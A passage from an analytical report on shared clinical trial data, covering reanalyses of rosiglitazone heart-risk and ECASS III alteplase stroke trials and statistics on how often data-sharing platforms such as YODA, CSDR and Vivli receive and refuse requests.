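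The estimate of 1.17 may well be too low. It comes from a method that weights each trial by the inverse of its variance, roughly by how precise its result is. Wallach and colleagues warn that such methods perform poorly when events are sparse, yet they put this one first. Their tables also include higher estimates from other methods for the same 280 heart attacks. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which generally works better with sparse data, gives 1.25 (0.99 to 1.60). A model that needs no continuity correction gives 1.27 (1.00 to 1.64). Peto's method, which Nissen and Wolski used, gives 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67), though it can mislead when the groups are as unequal as they were in many of these trials.

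Published numbers can therefore support calling the result either significant or not significant. The estimates differ less than those conclusions do. If 14 in 1,000 comparison patients have a heart attack, a ratio of 1.17 means two or three more per 1,000 on rosiglitazone, 1.30 means about four more, and Nissen and Wolski's 1.43 means six more. The data are consistent with any of these ratios, and most of the intervals also include no added risk.

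Wallach and colleagues could also have used the participant data to analyse when the events happened. They chose not to, because they couldn't have combined the results with those of the summary-only trials and because the trials weren't designed to measure long-term safety. They could still have analysed timing in the 33 trials alone, which would have addressed the limitation that Nissen and Wolski had named thirteen years earlier.

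### Heart attacks missing from the summaries

Earlier meta-analyses had used GSK's summary data for 29 of the trials for which Wallach and colleagues had full participant data. In 26 of the 29, the participant data showed more heart attacks than the summaries. The numbers matched in three trials, and the participant data showed fewer in one. (These add up to 30 trials, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Deaths from cardiovascular causes matched in 23 trials, while the participant data showed fewer in five and more in one.

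A higher count of heart attacks isn't necessarily more accurate. The team searched the trials' listings for MedDRA codes it had chosen. A broader list of codes finds more heart attacks, including some that a cardiologist with the patient's file might reject. Duke's reviewers, by contrast, had the case report forms for RECORD, including doctors' free-text notes. The 26 trials do show that the published totals depended heavily on how someone defined a heart attack, which a reader of the summaries couldn't check.

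The extra heart attacks also made little difference to the comparison between the drugs. When Wallach and colleagues analysed the trials with both kinds of data, they got broadly similar odds ratios from each kind. The summaries had apparently left out heart attacks in both groups, much as the Infuse papers had left out harms among patients with and without the product. Such undercounting makes a drug look safer in absolute terms but doesn't necessarily change how it compares with the alternative.

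Adding the trials that had only summary data lowered the ratio for heart attacks from 1.17 to 1.09. These trials more than doubled the number of patients but added only 83 heart attacks to the 280 already counted. At least one heart attack was recorded in 30 of the 33 trials with participant data, but in only 30 of the 103 without it. The median trial lasted about half a year in both groups, yet patients in the trials with participant data were nearly four times as likely to have a recorded heart attack.

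Some of that gap may be due to poor reporting. Wallach and colleagues also suggest that investigators may have recruited patients with healthier hearts after the 2007 scare. Working backwards from the two pooled results gives a ratio of about 0.9 for the added trials alone, with an interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.35. That interval includes 1.17, so the drop may be due to chance alone.

The reanalysis, much like RECORD, left a modest increase in heart attacks likely but unproven. Better access to the data from these trials probably couldn't have settled the question. Half of the 33 trials lasted 24 weeks or less, and most seem to have enrolled people at low risk. The team rated 30 of the 34 trials, counting RECORD, as having a high or unclear risk of bias from incomplete outcome data. The FDA had already drawn a lesson in 2008, when it told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase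 in major cardiovascular events before approval. If they couldn't also rule out a 30% increase, they might have to run another trial after approval.

### Deaths missing from the reanalysis

After publication, a critic questioned the paper's counts for RECORD and for ADOPT, another large GSK trial, in a response on the journal's website headed "Meta-analysis is flawed". The team checked its figures and found that it had undercounted deaths in ADOPT and three other trials. In June 2021 *The BMJ* published a correction under the original title. *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2021) reports that the number of fatal events in the three other trials was off by 28, 24 and 11.

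These errors are large, because the paper counted only 60 deaths in all 33 trials and the counts for the three trials were off by 63 fatal events. GSK's clinical study report for ADOPT lists 96 deaths, 48 of them during treatment. The paper's odds ratios for death therefore deserve very little weight.

Wallach, Krumholz and Ross (2021), in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, explain how this probably happened. GSK recorded deaths in a separate file for some trials, and the team thinks the file it received for ADOPT was incomplete, perhaps because of steps taken to protect patients' identities. The other three trials came without such a file, so the team had to look for deaths among the adverse events, where the labels varied between trials. They now advise researchers to compare their counts with the published ones, which would have caught the problem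 before publication.

The team couldn't tell whether the fault was in its analysis or in GSK's files. Its data use agreement had ended at about the time it submitted the article, and GSK was moving its data to another platform. By the time the team received the questions, it no longer had the original files and couldn't rerun the analysis. It could have applied for the data again, but the new files might not have matched the old ones.

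Wallach and colleagues say they are reassured that their overall conclusions still hold. That is plausible for heart failure, because the missing deaths would hardly affect that result. It is less clear for the composite, which includes deaths. If the missing deaths were spread evenly between the groups, they would shrink the 33% increase. Nobody has published the recalculated figure.

They propose that researchers keep access to their original files and code for a reasonable period, such as five years after publication, much as YODA already allows.

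## Alteplase given three to four and a half hours after a stroke

The evidence for giving alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, more than three hours after a stroke comes largely from one trial of 821 people. Outside analysts obtained the trial's records and found only small errors in the published figures. But the placebo group was sicker at the start, and when the analysts adjusted for this, the drug's benefit was no longer statistically significant.

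In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery and cuts off blood to part of the brain. Alteplase can reopen the artery, but it can also cause bleeding in the brain, and it helps less the later it is given. In 1995 the American NINDS trial found that patients who got the drug within three hours were at least 30% more likely to have little or no disability three months later. European regulators approved alteplase in 2002 and asked for a randomised trial of later treatment, which became ECASS III.

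### The 2008 trial

Between 2003 and 2007, centres in 19 European countries randomly assigned 418 patients to alteplase and 403 to placebo, as Hacke, Kaste and colleagues report in *Thrombolysis with Alteplase 3 to 4.5 Hours after Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2008). Neither the patients nor the doctors who assessed them knew who had received the drug. At first, the trial accepted patients three to four hours after their stroke. In 2005 the investigators extended the limit to four and a half hours, partly because recruitment was slow and partly because a pooled analysis of earlier trials had suggested that the drug still worked that late.

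The primary outcome was disability at 90 days, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A score of 0 or 1, meaning no significant disability, counted as a good recovery. In the alteplase group, 219 patients (52.4%) recovered well, compared with 182 (45.2%) in the placebo group. The odds ratio was 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.76 and a p-value of 0.04. If the difference in recovery rates is accurate, one more patient recovers well for every 14 treated. Ten patients on alteplase had a brain haemorrhage that made them markedly worse or killed them, compared with one on placebo, but overall death rates were similar.

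Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes the alteplase used in the trial, funded and monitored the trial and managed its data. The company's statistician and an outside statistician analysed the results in parallel, and a steering committee of academics had full access to the data once the database was locked. Three of the paper's 14 authors worked for the company, and nine of the other 11 had received fees or grants from it.

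The trial quickly changed medical advice. The American Heart Association recommended the later treatment in 2009, and by 2014 so did 12 of 13 clinical guidelines, according to Alper's *The Dangers of Selective Analysis* (2020). The European licence was extended to four and a half hours, based mainly on ECASS III, according to the British medicines regulator's *Discussion of individuals’ concerns on specific aspects of the supporting clinical evidence* (MHRA, 2014).

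### An unlucky draw

In ECASS III, random assignment happened to put sicker patients on placebo. In the placebo group, 14.1% of patients had had a previous stroke, compared with 7.7% in the alteplase group. The placebo patients' new strokes were also somewhat worse, averaging 11.6 on the NIHSS severity scale, compared with 10.7 in the alteplase group. Both differences favoured the drug, because people with a severe or repeated stroke tend to recover less well.

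The journal first gave the p-value for the difference in earlier strokes as 0.03 and later corrected it to 0.003. Sensible Medicine's *The other trials of thrombolysis in acute stroke* calls a difference that large "darn curious". But the trial paper compared the groups in 14 ways, and if those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 4%. That is unusual but poor evidence of tampering, especially since a central telephone system assigned the patients to their groups.

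Analysts generally adjust for such differences with a regression model. The model estimates from all the patients how much a previous stroke or a higher severity score reduces the chance of recovery. It then estimates the drug's effect among patients who are alike in those respects.

By a rough calculation, the imbalances in earlier strokes and severity could account for about 4 of the 7.2 percentage points by which alteplase beat placebo. Suppose that, whatever the treatment, 50% of patients with a first stroke recover well but only 30% of those who have had one before do. A useless drug would then appear 1.3 percentage points better than placebo, because fewer patients on it had had an earlier stroke. Suppose also that each extra point of severity lowers the chance of a good recovery by 3 percentage points. The severity difference of 0.9 would then add another 2.7 percentage points.

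The unadjusted gap of 7.2 points has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 14. Under these assumptions, adjustment would leave a gap of about 3 points, with an interval of roughly −4 to 10. The real figures depend on how strongly the two characteristics affected recovery in this trial, but the gap would lose statistical significance if it shrank by only about half a point.

The SGEM (2020), a podcast for emergency doctors, goes too far when it suggests that the difference in earlier strokes could fully explain the trial's result. Even if every patient with a first stroke had recovered well and no patient who had had an earlier stroke did, the difference would have produced a gap of only 6.4 points.

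### Repeating the published analysis

Brian Alper, a doctor who founded the clinical reference service DynaMed, had doubted the trial for years. DynaMed had judged the evidence insufficient to recommend the later treatment, partly because of the imbalances. In 2015 he and his colleagues asked the ECASS III investigators to collaborate on an adjusted analysis or share the data. The investigators replied that their own adjusted analysis was enough, but said the sponsor could supply the data.

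The team got the records through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, according to *52 in 52*, a summary for emergency doctors (Inman, 2023). It took several years to obtain the data, analyse them and check points with Boehringer Ingelheim. Alper, Foster and colleagues published the results in *Thrombolysis with alteplase 3–4.5 hours after acute ischaemic stroke* (2020). Alper declared no financial interest in any stroke treatment, though his earlier criticism gave him a reputation to defend.

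The team first tried to reproduce the paper's tables and found a few small discrepancies. It counted 209 alteplase patients with almost no neurological symptoms after 90 days, instead of the 210 reported in the paper. That difference of one patient raises the p-value for this outcome from about 0.043 to just over 0.050, so the result no longer meets the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The team also found that the investigators had used a version of the severity score with a maximum of 46, not the 42 stated in the paper.

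The investigators' adjusted analysis was harder to reproduce. It had given an odds ratio of 1.42 (1.02 to 1.98), which seemed to show that the imbalances didn't matter. Hacke and colleagues put all the baseline characteristics into a model and kept those with a p-value below 0.10. In the text of their paper they list severity, smoking, time to treatment and high blood pressure, but in a table note they list only severity and time. Neither list includes earlier strokes, the largest imbalance in the trial.

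Alper and colleagues could match the adjusted result only by making three choices that were not in the protocol or the statistical analysis plan. They had to leave out patients with incomplete severity scores, group the remaining scores into five bands, and group the time to treatment into 15-minute bands. Alper assigns each choice a 30% chance and calculates a 2.7% chance of all three, which he takes as a sign that the investigators did not choose their method by chance.

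That calculation is weak because the 30% is a guess and almost any detailed analysis looks improbable if one multiplies the chances of each decision behind it. It would be more useful to know whether the investigators had tried other versions first, but the data can't show that. The investigators also labelled their adjusted analysis as post hoc, meaning they designed it after the trial. Still, an adjusted analysis that depends on three unplanned choices and leaves out earlier strokes is poor support for the main finding.

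### What changed after adjustment

Alper and colleagues adjusted for stroke severity and earlier strokes, the only two characteristics on which the groups differed significantly, and used several statistical methods. The table compares their results with the original odds ratios (95% intervals in brackets).

| Outcome | Published odds ratio, unadjusted | Published p | Reanalysis after adjustment |
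|---|---|---|---|
| No significant disability (Rankin 0–1, primary) | 1.34 (1.02 to 1.76) | 0.04 | No significant benefit |
| Able to live independently (Rankin 0–2) | 1.30 (0.95 to 1.78) | 0.11 | No significant benefit |
| Symptomatic brain haemorrhage | 9.85 (1.26 to 77.32) | 0.008 | Still significantly more common |

The result also depended on what was assumed about missing data. According to Inman, a small benefit on the primary outcome remained in most of the team's best-case analyses, but in the worst case no measure of benefit was significant, even without adjustment.

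The trial had lost track of 23 patients, 13 on alteplase and ten on placebo, and Hacke and colleagues counted all of them as poor recoveries. If the ten on placebo had actually recovered well and the 13 on alteplase had not, the gap would have been 4.7 points, with a p-value of about 0.17. If it had been the other way round, the gap would have been 10.3 points. The SGEM calculates that a different outcome for a single patient could have made the primary result non-significant. (That is with Fisher's exact test. With the chi-square test that the investigators used, it takes two patients.)

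### Two defensible analyses

The best argument for the original result is that the investigators compared the groups without adjustment, as they had decided in advance. The usual 5% risk of a false positive already includes trials in which chance puts the sicker patients on placebo. Alper's team chose its adjustment when it already knew the result. Even *Alteplase for Acute Ischemic Stroke Beyond 3 hours*, a review sympathetic to the team, accepts that an unplanned reanalysis carries a risk of bias.

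But the 5% is a rate over many trials. In this one, we know that the random assignment favoured alteplase, so an estimate that ignores this is probably too high. Severity was also an obvious variable to adjust for, since Hacke and colleagues called it a strong predictor of recovery. Adjusting for earlier strokes is more debatable, because the team picked that variable after seeing that the groups differed. Statisticians generally prefer to choose variables in advance for how well they predict the outcome, whether or not the groups are unbalanced.

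In stroke trials, adjustment usually increases statistical power, the ability to detect a real benefit, although another objection to adjustment is that it can reduce power. *Should stroke trials adjust functional outcome for baseline prognostic factors?* reports simulations in which adjusting for good predictors of recovery could reduce the number of patients needed by at least 20% to 30%.

ECASS III was underpowered for a simpler reason, which was its small size relative to the benefit it was designed to detect. Hacke and colleagues calculated that 400 patients per group would give a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.4. A standard calculation using the placebo group's 45% recovery rate puts that chance at only about two in three. If the true benefit were 4 percentage points, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

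The SGEM is therefore wrong to treat the reanalysis as "affirming the lack of benefit". A trial this small would be expected to give a non-significant result whether alteplase had a modest benefit or none. Alper and colleagues showed that the 2008 finding depended on leaving the imbalances uncorrected, but not that the planned analysis was wrong or that the drug doesn't work in this window.

In the earlier NINDS trial, the alteplase group also started with milder strokes. Some reanalyses that adjusted for this difference no longer found a benefit, while others still did, according to The SGEM (2021).

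### Evidence from other trials

Supporters of the later treatment can also point to pooled participant data from six earlier trials with 2,775 patients. That analysis, which persuaded the investigators to extend ECASS III's time limit, gave an odds ratio of 1.40 for a good outcome with treatment between three and four and a half hours. The result is close to ECASS III's 1.34 and is unaffected by that trial's imbalances.

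*Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity on the effects of intravenous thrombolysis* (Emberson, Lansberg and colleagues, 2014) pooled data on 6,756 patients from nine trials and concluded that alteplase improves recovery when doctors give it within four and a half hours of a stroke. The Stroke Thrombolysis Trialists' Collaboration, which did the work, had published its analysis plan the year before. The pooled analysis is stronger evidence than any one trial, but it isn't independent of the dispute, because ECASS III is one of the nine trials and Hacke was a co-author.

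IST-3, the largest of the nine trials, had a result in the opposite direction. Among its 1,177 patients in this window, 32% of those given alteplase did well, compared with 38% of those not given it. The odds ratio was 0.73, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.50 to 1.07. The SGEM notes that by the usual 95% interval, patients did significantly worse with alteplase. But the SGEM is changing the statistical standard after seeing the result, and for only one subgroup of the trial, which is the kind of flexibility that critics of ECASS III object to.

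The pooled results make a modest benefit more likely than the reanalysis alone would suggest. Doctors still have to weigh that benefit against a clear increase in brain haemorrhages.

### Little change in practice

The reanalysis does not appear to have changed guidelines. The American College of Emergency Physicians had already said in 2015 that doctors "should" offer alteplase within three hours but "may" offer it to carefully selected patients up to four and a half. In 2023 Inman wrote that guidelines still supported treatment in the later window, mainly because of ECASS III. The reanalysis made him seriously question that treatment, but he planned to keep following his hospital's guidelines for individual patients.

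Newer trials mostly address other questions. Some have tested alteplase more than four and a half hours after a stroke, in patients whose scans show brain tissue that doctors might still save. Boehringer Ingelheim's *Trial Statistical Analysis Plan* (2023) describes a Chinese trial that compares alteplase with a newer clot-dissolving drug, tenecteplase, within four and a half hours of a stroke. Such a trial can show which drug works better, but without a placebo group it can't measure how much alteplase helps. Now that alteplase is standard care, doctors would find it hard to justify giving these patients a placebo.

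Boehringer Ingelheim now shares the ECASS III records through Vivli. Another team has requested them to help predict how much individual patients would benefit from alteplase, according to Vivli's *Prediction of the treatment benefit of intravenous alteplase treatment*. A third group could repeat the adjusted analysis after asking stroke specialists who haven't seen the data to choose the variables. This would avoid the main objection to both earlier analyses, but with only 821 patients the confidence interval would still be wide.

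## How often shared trial data are requested, and what cannot be obtained

The four products discussed so far are exceptions because outsiders used their trial data to check the sponsor's conclusions. Researchers have sent YODA, CSDR and Vivli at least 3,400 requests in total, and the number is still growing. But most want the data to answer questions of their own, and data from many trials still cannot be obtained.

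### An early count

In March 2016, Ann Marie Navar and colleagues at the Duke Clinical Research Institute published a count of data requests in *JAMA*. It covered CSDR, YODA and SOAR, a smaller scheme for trials run by Bristol Myers Squibb, from the opening of each platform until the end of 2015. According to Clinical Research News' *Researchers Find Uses for Open Access Trial Databases* (2016), researchers had submitted 234 proposals and asked for 505 of the 3,255 trials on offer.

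Reviewers rejected only 12 of the 177 proposals that met the initial requirements, and 113 projects had reached a signed agreement. Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study Published in JAMA* (2016) reports that 77 of those 113 projects had no direct funding. Duke's executive director, Eric Peterson, attributed the limited use to "a failure to get the word out".

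Only one of the 113 projects had led to a publication, and it contradicted the original article. This was presumably the reanalysis of Study 329. The count came too early to measure output fairly. The Study 329 team took well over a year to publish after GSK's approval, so a team that got its data in the summer of 2015 could hardly have published by the end of the year.

### Growth since 2016

CSDR grew steadily at first. In 2017 Applied Clinical Trials reported 335 requests and more than 3,460 listed trials. By March 2020 CSDR had received over 560 requests, and the annual number had risen from 85 in 2017 to 105 in 2019. The annual number then fell by about half. CSDR's *Metrics* page lists 757 proposals up to April 2024, so it received fewer than 200 in the previous four years. Companies were moving to Vivli during that time, so researchers were probably requesting data there rather than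 losing interest.

Vivli had approved 84 requests by around 2020. By 1 October 2026, according to its own figures, it had received 2,233 requests and approved 1,054. Requests received averaged about 270 a year since it opened, compared with CSDR's 105 in 2019.

YODA is smaller. It had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials by August 2018 and rejected none, according to Ross and colleagues. Clinical Leader reported 431 approved proposals and 157 publications by January 2025. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* had reported 433 approvals about two months earlier, so at least one of the counts is slightly off. A year after Clinical Leader's count, Yale School of Public Health reported 215 publications from 166 projects.

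| Platform | Date | Trials listed | Requests | Approved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDR | 2017 | over 3,460 | 335 | – | – |
| CSDR | around 2020 | 2,897 | over 560 | 313 | 61 |
| CSDR | April 2024 | 3,072 | 757 | 484 | 129 |
| YODA | August 2018 | 270 | 100 | 90 | 12 |
| YODA | around 2020 | 395 | – | 159 | 27 |
| YODA | January 2025 | – | – | 431 | 157 |
| YODA | January 2026 | over 500 | – | – | 215 |
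| Vivli | around 2020 | 5,426 | – | 84 | 4 |
| Vivli | October 2026 | 8,711 | 2,233 | 1,054 | 646 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. In the last column, CSDR's figures and those from around 2020 are numbers of projects that led to a publication. The others are numbers of publications, and one project can produce several. Vivli's categories also overlap. Its approved, denied, withdrawn and unfinished requests add up to 2,532, about 300 more than it has received.

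Even so, the platforms produce more research than they used to. Around 2020, CSDR, Vivli, YODA and SOAR had approved 586 requests between them. Of these, 95 had led to a journal article and another 42 had reported results in some other way, such as a conference abstract, so fewer than a quarter had reported anything. YODA's 166 projects with publications are equivalent to nearly four in ten of the proposals it had approved a year before that count. The improvement is partly due to researchers having had more time to finish.

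### Where requests fail

CSDR publishes enough detail to show what happened to each of its 757 proposals. By April 2024, about half of the research teams (374) had received data, and 44 proposals were still in progress. The other 339 had failed, most of them because the researchers themselves had abandoned them.

| Outcome before data access | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Researchers withdrew or stopped replying | 218 |
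| Review panel rejected the proposal or advised resubmission | 91 |
| Proposal failed the initial requirements | 24 |
| Researchers would not accept the contract | 4 |
| Conflict of interest or competitive risk | 2 |

Many researchers gave up before the independent panel had seen their proposals. Another 60 dropped out at the contract stage, after the panel had approved their proposals, which wasted the time spent preparing and reviewing them. Standard contracts should help, because CSDR notes that the legal stage goes much faster if the researcher's institution accepts the standard agreement.

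The pattern is similar at Vivli, where researchers have withdrawn 865 requests, about three times the 281 that contributors have denied. Some researchers may have withdrawn before a formal refusal because they heard that the company was unlikely to agree, or that preparing the data would take many months. Vivli's totals don't separate these withdrawals from those made for other reasons, such as a loss of interest or a change of job.

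YODA gives more detail about its withdrawals, though there were only eight by August 2018. In three cases, the researchers wanted to download the data and couldn't. In two, the data could not answer the research question. Two other researchers never replied when YODA asked for clarification, and the last had an approved project but lacked the resources to carry it out. Two of the withdrawn requests led to direct collaborations with Johnson & Johnson, which may be good for science but are not independent checks.

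Getting the data doesn't guarantee a result either. Of the 82 YODA projects with access by August 2018, researchers had discontinued 19 because they lacked time or statistical skills. Eleven projects had produced at least one publication, seven had an article under review, and most of the rest were still in progress.

Waiting times probably contribute to these losses, but there are few recent figures. CSDR reports that for 47 proposals submitted in 2021, the initial checks by Wellcome and the companies took two months on average, and the independent panel's review took one. The average wait from submission to data was 5.5 months, a little longer than in 2019, but CSDR based this on only four projects, which is too few to show a trend. CSDR blames delays on universities' legal reviews, slow replies to the panel's questions, the companies' meeting schedules and enquiries about unlisted trials.

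### Few requests are meant as checks

Navar and colleagues classified the 113 projects with signed agreements by their main objective. Fifty were secondary analyses of a treatment's effect, for example in a particular group of patients. Another 31 looked for predictors of treatment response or studied the disease itself. Only five (4.4%) aimed to validate a trial's main result.

The share was even lower around 2020. Of the 586 requests the four platforms had approved by then, only four were for reanalyses or attempts to corroborate earlier findings. Three were at CSDR, one was at YODA, and none were at Vivli or SOAR.

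In YODA's own figures, reported by Ross and colleagues, 24 of the first 100 requests were meant to validate earlier research on whether a treatment was safe or effective. The later count found only one such project among 159 approved YODA requests. Researchers' aims can't have changed that much in about two years, so the difference must come mainly from how people classified the projects.

YODA let applicants name several purposes, and its first 100 requests named 187. The most common were new research on a treatment, with 57, and meta-analysis, with 45. A team that wanted to pool ten trials and check whether the published benefit held up might reasonably claim three purposes, but someone who had to choose one label would probably call the project a meta-analysis.

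Neither method measures checking very well. Applicants may call a project "validation" when it tests the sponsor's claim only in passing. But the strict count would probably miss the rosiglitazone reanalysis, which was a meta-analysis that also directly tested the drug's safety. The share of projects that meaningfully check a sponsor's claim is probably between 1% and 24%. Vivli's running totals don't separate checks from other projects, but if Navar's 4.4% applied to the requests Vivli has approved, about 46 of them would be checks. With the later figure of 0.7%, there would be about seven.

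Outsiders can also request documents from regulators. Between 2010 and 2013, EMA received 750 requests for material that companies had submitted to get their drugs authorised, and granted 480. Some requests presumably came from competitors or lawyers. But clinical study reports were enough to expose the missing harms in the Infuse papers, so an analyst who gets one from a regulator may not need a platform.

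In an email to Applied Clinical Trials, Navar gave three reasons why so few people try to validate trials. Nobody funds the work. Leading journals are unlikely to publish a paper that confirms what everyone already believed. Researchers would rather pursue their own questions than repeat someone else's analysis.

These reasons are convincing however well known the platforms are. After ten years and thousands of requests, "failure to get the word out" is a weaker explanation. University scientists need grants and publications, and a reanalysis that finds nothing wrong is a poor way to get either. They therefore have an incentive to check trials that already look suspicious, which helps catch bad trials but gives a distorted picture of trials in general. Some researchers propose to check trials more broadly, but companies on Vivli have refused several of those projects.

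Navar proposed paying for validation studies and making sure their results are made public, whatever they are. She told Pink Sheet that a trial's original plan could include a validation study and name the outside group that would do it. Nobody could then accuse the analysts of picking a trial because they disliked its result. But the sponsor writes the trial's plan, so it might also choose the analysts, and it would have an incentive to choose friendly ones. Someone else would have to choose them, as Yale did for Infuse.

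### How to read the share of trials requested

By August 2018, researchers had requested data from 183 of the 270 Johnson & Johnson trials listed by YODA, or 68%. Ross and colleagues compare this with about 15% on platforms where companies prepare their data in advance. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that outsiders examine Johnson & Johnson's trials four times as thoroughly as other companies' trials.

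YODA began with a list of fairly recent trials of commonly used products, chosen because researchers were likely to want them. It then added trials when someone asked about them. By August 2018, these enquiries had identified 124 more trials that the company could share. A trial listed because a researcher wanted it is much more likely to be requested than one a company listed under a general policy.

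If all 124 of these trials were on the list by then and researchers had formally requested every one, they had requested 59 of the other 146, or 40%. The real effect was probably smaller, because only 31 of the 161 enquiries led to a full request. The way YODA built its list explains some of the gap with other platforms, but probably not all of it.

A few very large requests can also raise the percentage of trials counted as requested. YODA's median request was for three trials, but one researcher originally requested all 123, and that request may have accounted for dozens of the trials counted even after the researcher narrowed it. The project examined how well trial populations represent patients and did not test whether the drugs worked.

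Vivli's figures have the same problem. It reports 5,566 "studies accessed", which would be 64% of the studies it lists if they were all different. More likely, it counts a trial each time someone gets access to it.

Demand for shared trial data is very uneven. The US National Cancer Institute ran two screening trials, one for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer and the other for lung cancer. Its website for sharing the data received over 450 requests in the first four years. The three platforms in Navar's count had received 234 requests in under three years for 3,255 trials, and Medtronic's Infuse trials attracted four.

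Reanalysis was one reason for sharing the screening data. But *Data sharing in clinical trials* explains that the data were also useful for studying the causes of cancer and for work on medical images. Many of the requests therefore probably had nothing to do with whether screening works. Screening also interests far more researchers than a spinal implant does. Most trials will never attract nearly as much attention, even if their data are easy to get.

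The share of listed trials that researchers have requested is a poor measure of how well outsiders check sponsors, because many of the trials are old, small or about products that few doctors use, and it doesn't matter much if nobody looks at them again. A more useful figure would be how many of the trials behind drug approvals and treatment guidelines outsiders have checked, but the platforms don't publish it.

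### Trials that outsiders cannot get

By August 2018, researchers had asked YODA about 207 unlisted trials, of which 83 (40%) were unavailable. Ross and colleagues give the reasons, and the counts add up to 87 because some trials apparently had more than one.

| Reason | Trials |
|---|---|
| Still running, or finished less than 18 months earlier | 26 |
| Outside the sharing policy, such as early trials in healthy volunteers | 25 |
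| Product not yet approved by regulators | 17 |
| Another company with rights to the data had not agreed | 11 |
| Documents not in English | 5 |
| Researcher told to ask another company | 2 |
| Data could not be converted to electronic form | 1 |

No trial on YODA's list was unavailable because the company couldn't hide patients' identities, and this was rarely a reason for refusal on Vivli. This suggests that privacy is a smaller obstacle than one would expect from the debate about data sharing. The terms of patients' consent may still prevent sharing in some cases, but YODA's list doesn't include them as a reason.

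About half of the 83 trials were only temporarily unavailable, because they were recent or the product was awaiting approval. Others may never become available, because a partner company can refuse indefinitely and nobody is likely to spend much money translating an old trial's paperwork. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) adds that some older trials are on YODA's public list of unavailable trials because no one has digitised their data. Researchers who want a trial outside the policy can send YODA a short case for an exception, but only one had done so by August 2018.

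Other companies turned down more. CSDR's figures up to September 2022 cover enquiries about 1,791 unlisted trials at twelve companies. The companies agreed to share 726 of these and refused 1,034, or 58%. The differences between companies are large:

| Company | Unlisted trials requested | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | 303 | 86 | 28% |
| Boehringer Ingelheim | 74 | 31 | 42% |
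| Lilly | 205 | 113 | 55% |
| Novartis | 487 | 298 | 61% |
| Roche | 217 | 148 | 68% |
| Sanofi | 187 | 127 | 68% |
| Takeda | 100 | 77 | 77% |
| Astellas | 99 | 77 | 78% |
| Eisai | 67 | 61 | 91% |

A company may refuse many enquiries without hiding anything. If it already lists every trial it can share, it will refuse most enquiries about unlisted trials, while a company with a short list can agree to many. Researchers may also have asked about trials that were still running or that belonged to someone else. But GSK, which had one of the longest records of sharing, still agreed to about 70% of what people asked for, so the other companies could probably have done better.

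These figures also leave out companies that accept no data requests and studies that outsiders have never heard of, such as Medtronic's chart review of Infuse.

Sharing is much rarer outside the platforms. *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined 313,990 studies registered in the United States' public database between 2000 and 2023. Only 10.3% of the lead investigators said they intended to share participant data. The odds of intending to share were about twice as high for clinical trials as for observational studies, and 1.6 times as high for studies registered after 2018 as for earlier ones. These figures include many university studies, and companies aren't the only ones reluctant to share.

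Investigators don't always share the data they promise, either. After medical journals began requiring a data-sharing statement in trial papers, investigators promised data for most of the trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. But they had deposited the data for only 17 of the 89 articles whose data were promised in a repository. Many authors were waiting for regulators or for an embargo to end. Of the 334 articles with a promise of data, 158 had an embargo, and about half of these embargoes lasted more than a year or had no stated end.

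*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the main guideline on how to report randomised trials, says that data from most of these trials are not shared. In 2020, Ventresca and colleagues concluded that researchers' success in getting participant data had not improved, even though policies had changed and more researchers were trying to pool the data.

A reanalyst's chance of getting trial data in 2026 therefore depends heavily on which trial she wants. She will very probably get the data if a large drug company ran the trial, the product has been on the market for a few years and the trial is on YODA's list. If the trial is on Vivli instead, her chances are still fair, though the company may refuse. If the trial is recent, jointly owned or run by a company that doesn't share data, she will probably have only what regulators and journals have published.

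### Whether sharing is worth the cost

Sharing trial data involves finding the files, removing identifying details, preparing the documents, paying for the secure platform and answering researchers' questions. Johnson & Johnson representatives told the Future of Privacy Forum that supporting the platform was a considerable expense, though they apparently gave no figure. Critics can reasonably ask whether the money is well spent when researchers request only some of the trials and so few researchers check the original results.

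The case against data sharing is strongest for companies that prepare the data from every trial in advance. If outsiders request only 15% of the trials, the company prepares six or seven for each one that somebody wants. YODA avoids most of this waste by having the company prepare unlisted trials on request, but researchers then have to wait. *Data sharing in clinical trials*, a paper from the public sector, similarly concludes that the resources spent on sharing should be proportional to the likely number of requests, so a system built for two famous screening trials may make no sense for less interesting ones.

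Sharing data only from trials that many people want to study is sensible for research in general, but less so for checking sponsors, because it would leave out obscure trials with dubious results. Counting requests also treats them all as equally valuable. The reanalysis of Study 329 came from a single request, and it probably did more to show how useful shared data can be than dozens of subgroup analyses.

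Supporters of sharing can also argue that it does good even when nobody requests the data, because a company that knows outsiders could examine its records may report its results more honestly. Similarly, tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, but the possibility of an audit presumably stops some people from cheating. If sharing works this way, the number of requests is a poor measure of its value.

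It's a reasonable argument, but the conditions for deterrence are not very good because the risk of a check has been low for most trials. Navar and colleagues found five validation projects for 3,255 trials. Even if each project had covered ten different trials, only about 1.5% of the trials would have been checked in those first years. The risk was much higher under YODA's broader definition of validation. If its 24 validation requests covered three different trials each, they reached 72 of the 270 trials, or more than a quarter.

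The average matters less than the risk for a particular product. Critics go after drugs that sell well or already have a bad reputation, so a company with a controversial bestseller can expect an outside check eventually. But the check may do the company little harm. GSK's worst penalties over Study 329 came from prosecutors, three years before the reanalysis, and the misleading article stayed in the journal without a warning for a decade after it.

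Data sharing also can't have deterred misreporting in many of the listed trials, because sponsors finished and published them before agreeing to share any data. For newer trials, the deterrent is weaker if a company can refuse requests or keep a trial off the list. Johnson & Johnson's arrangement with Yale should deter misreporting better than most, since the company can't block a check of a listed trial.

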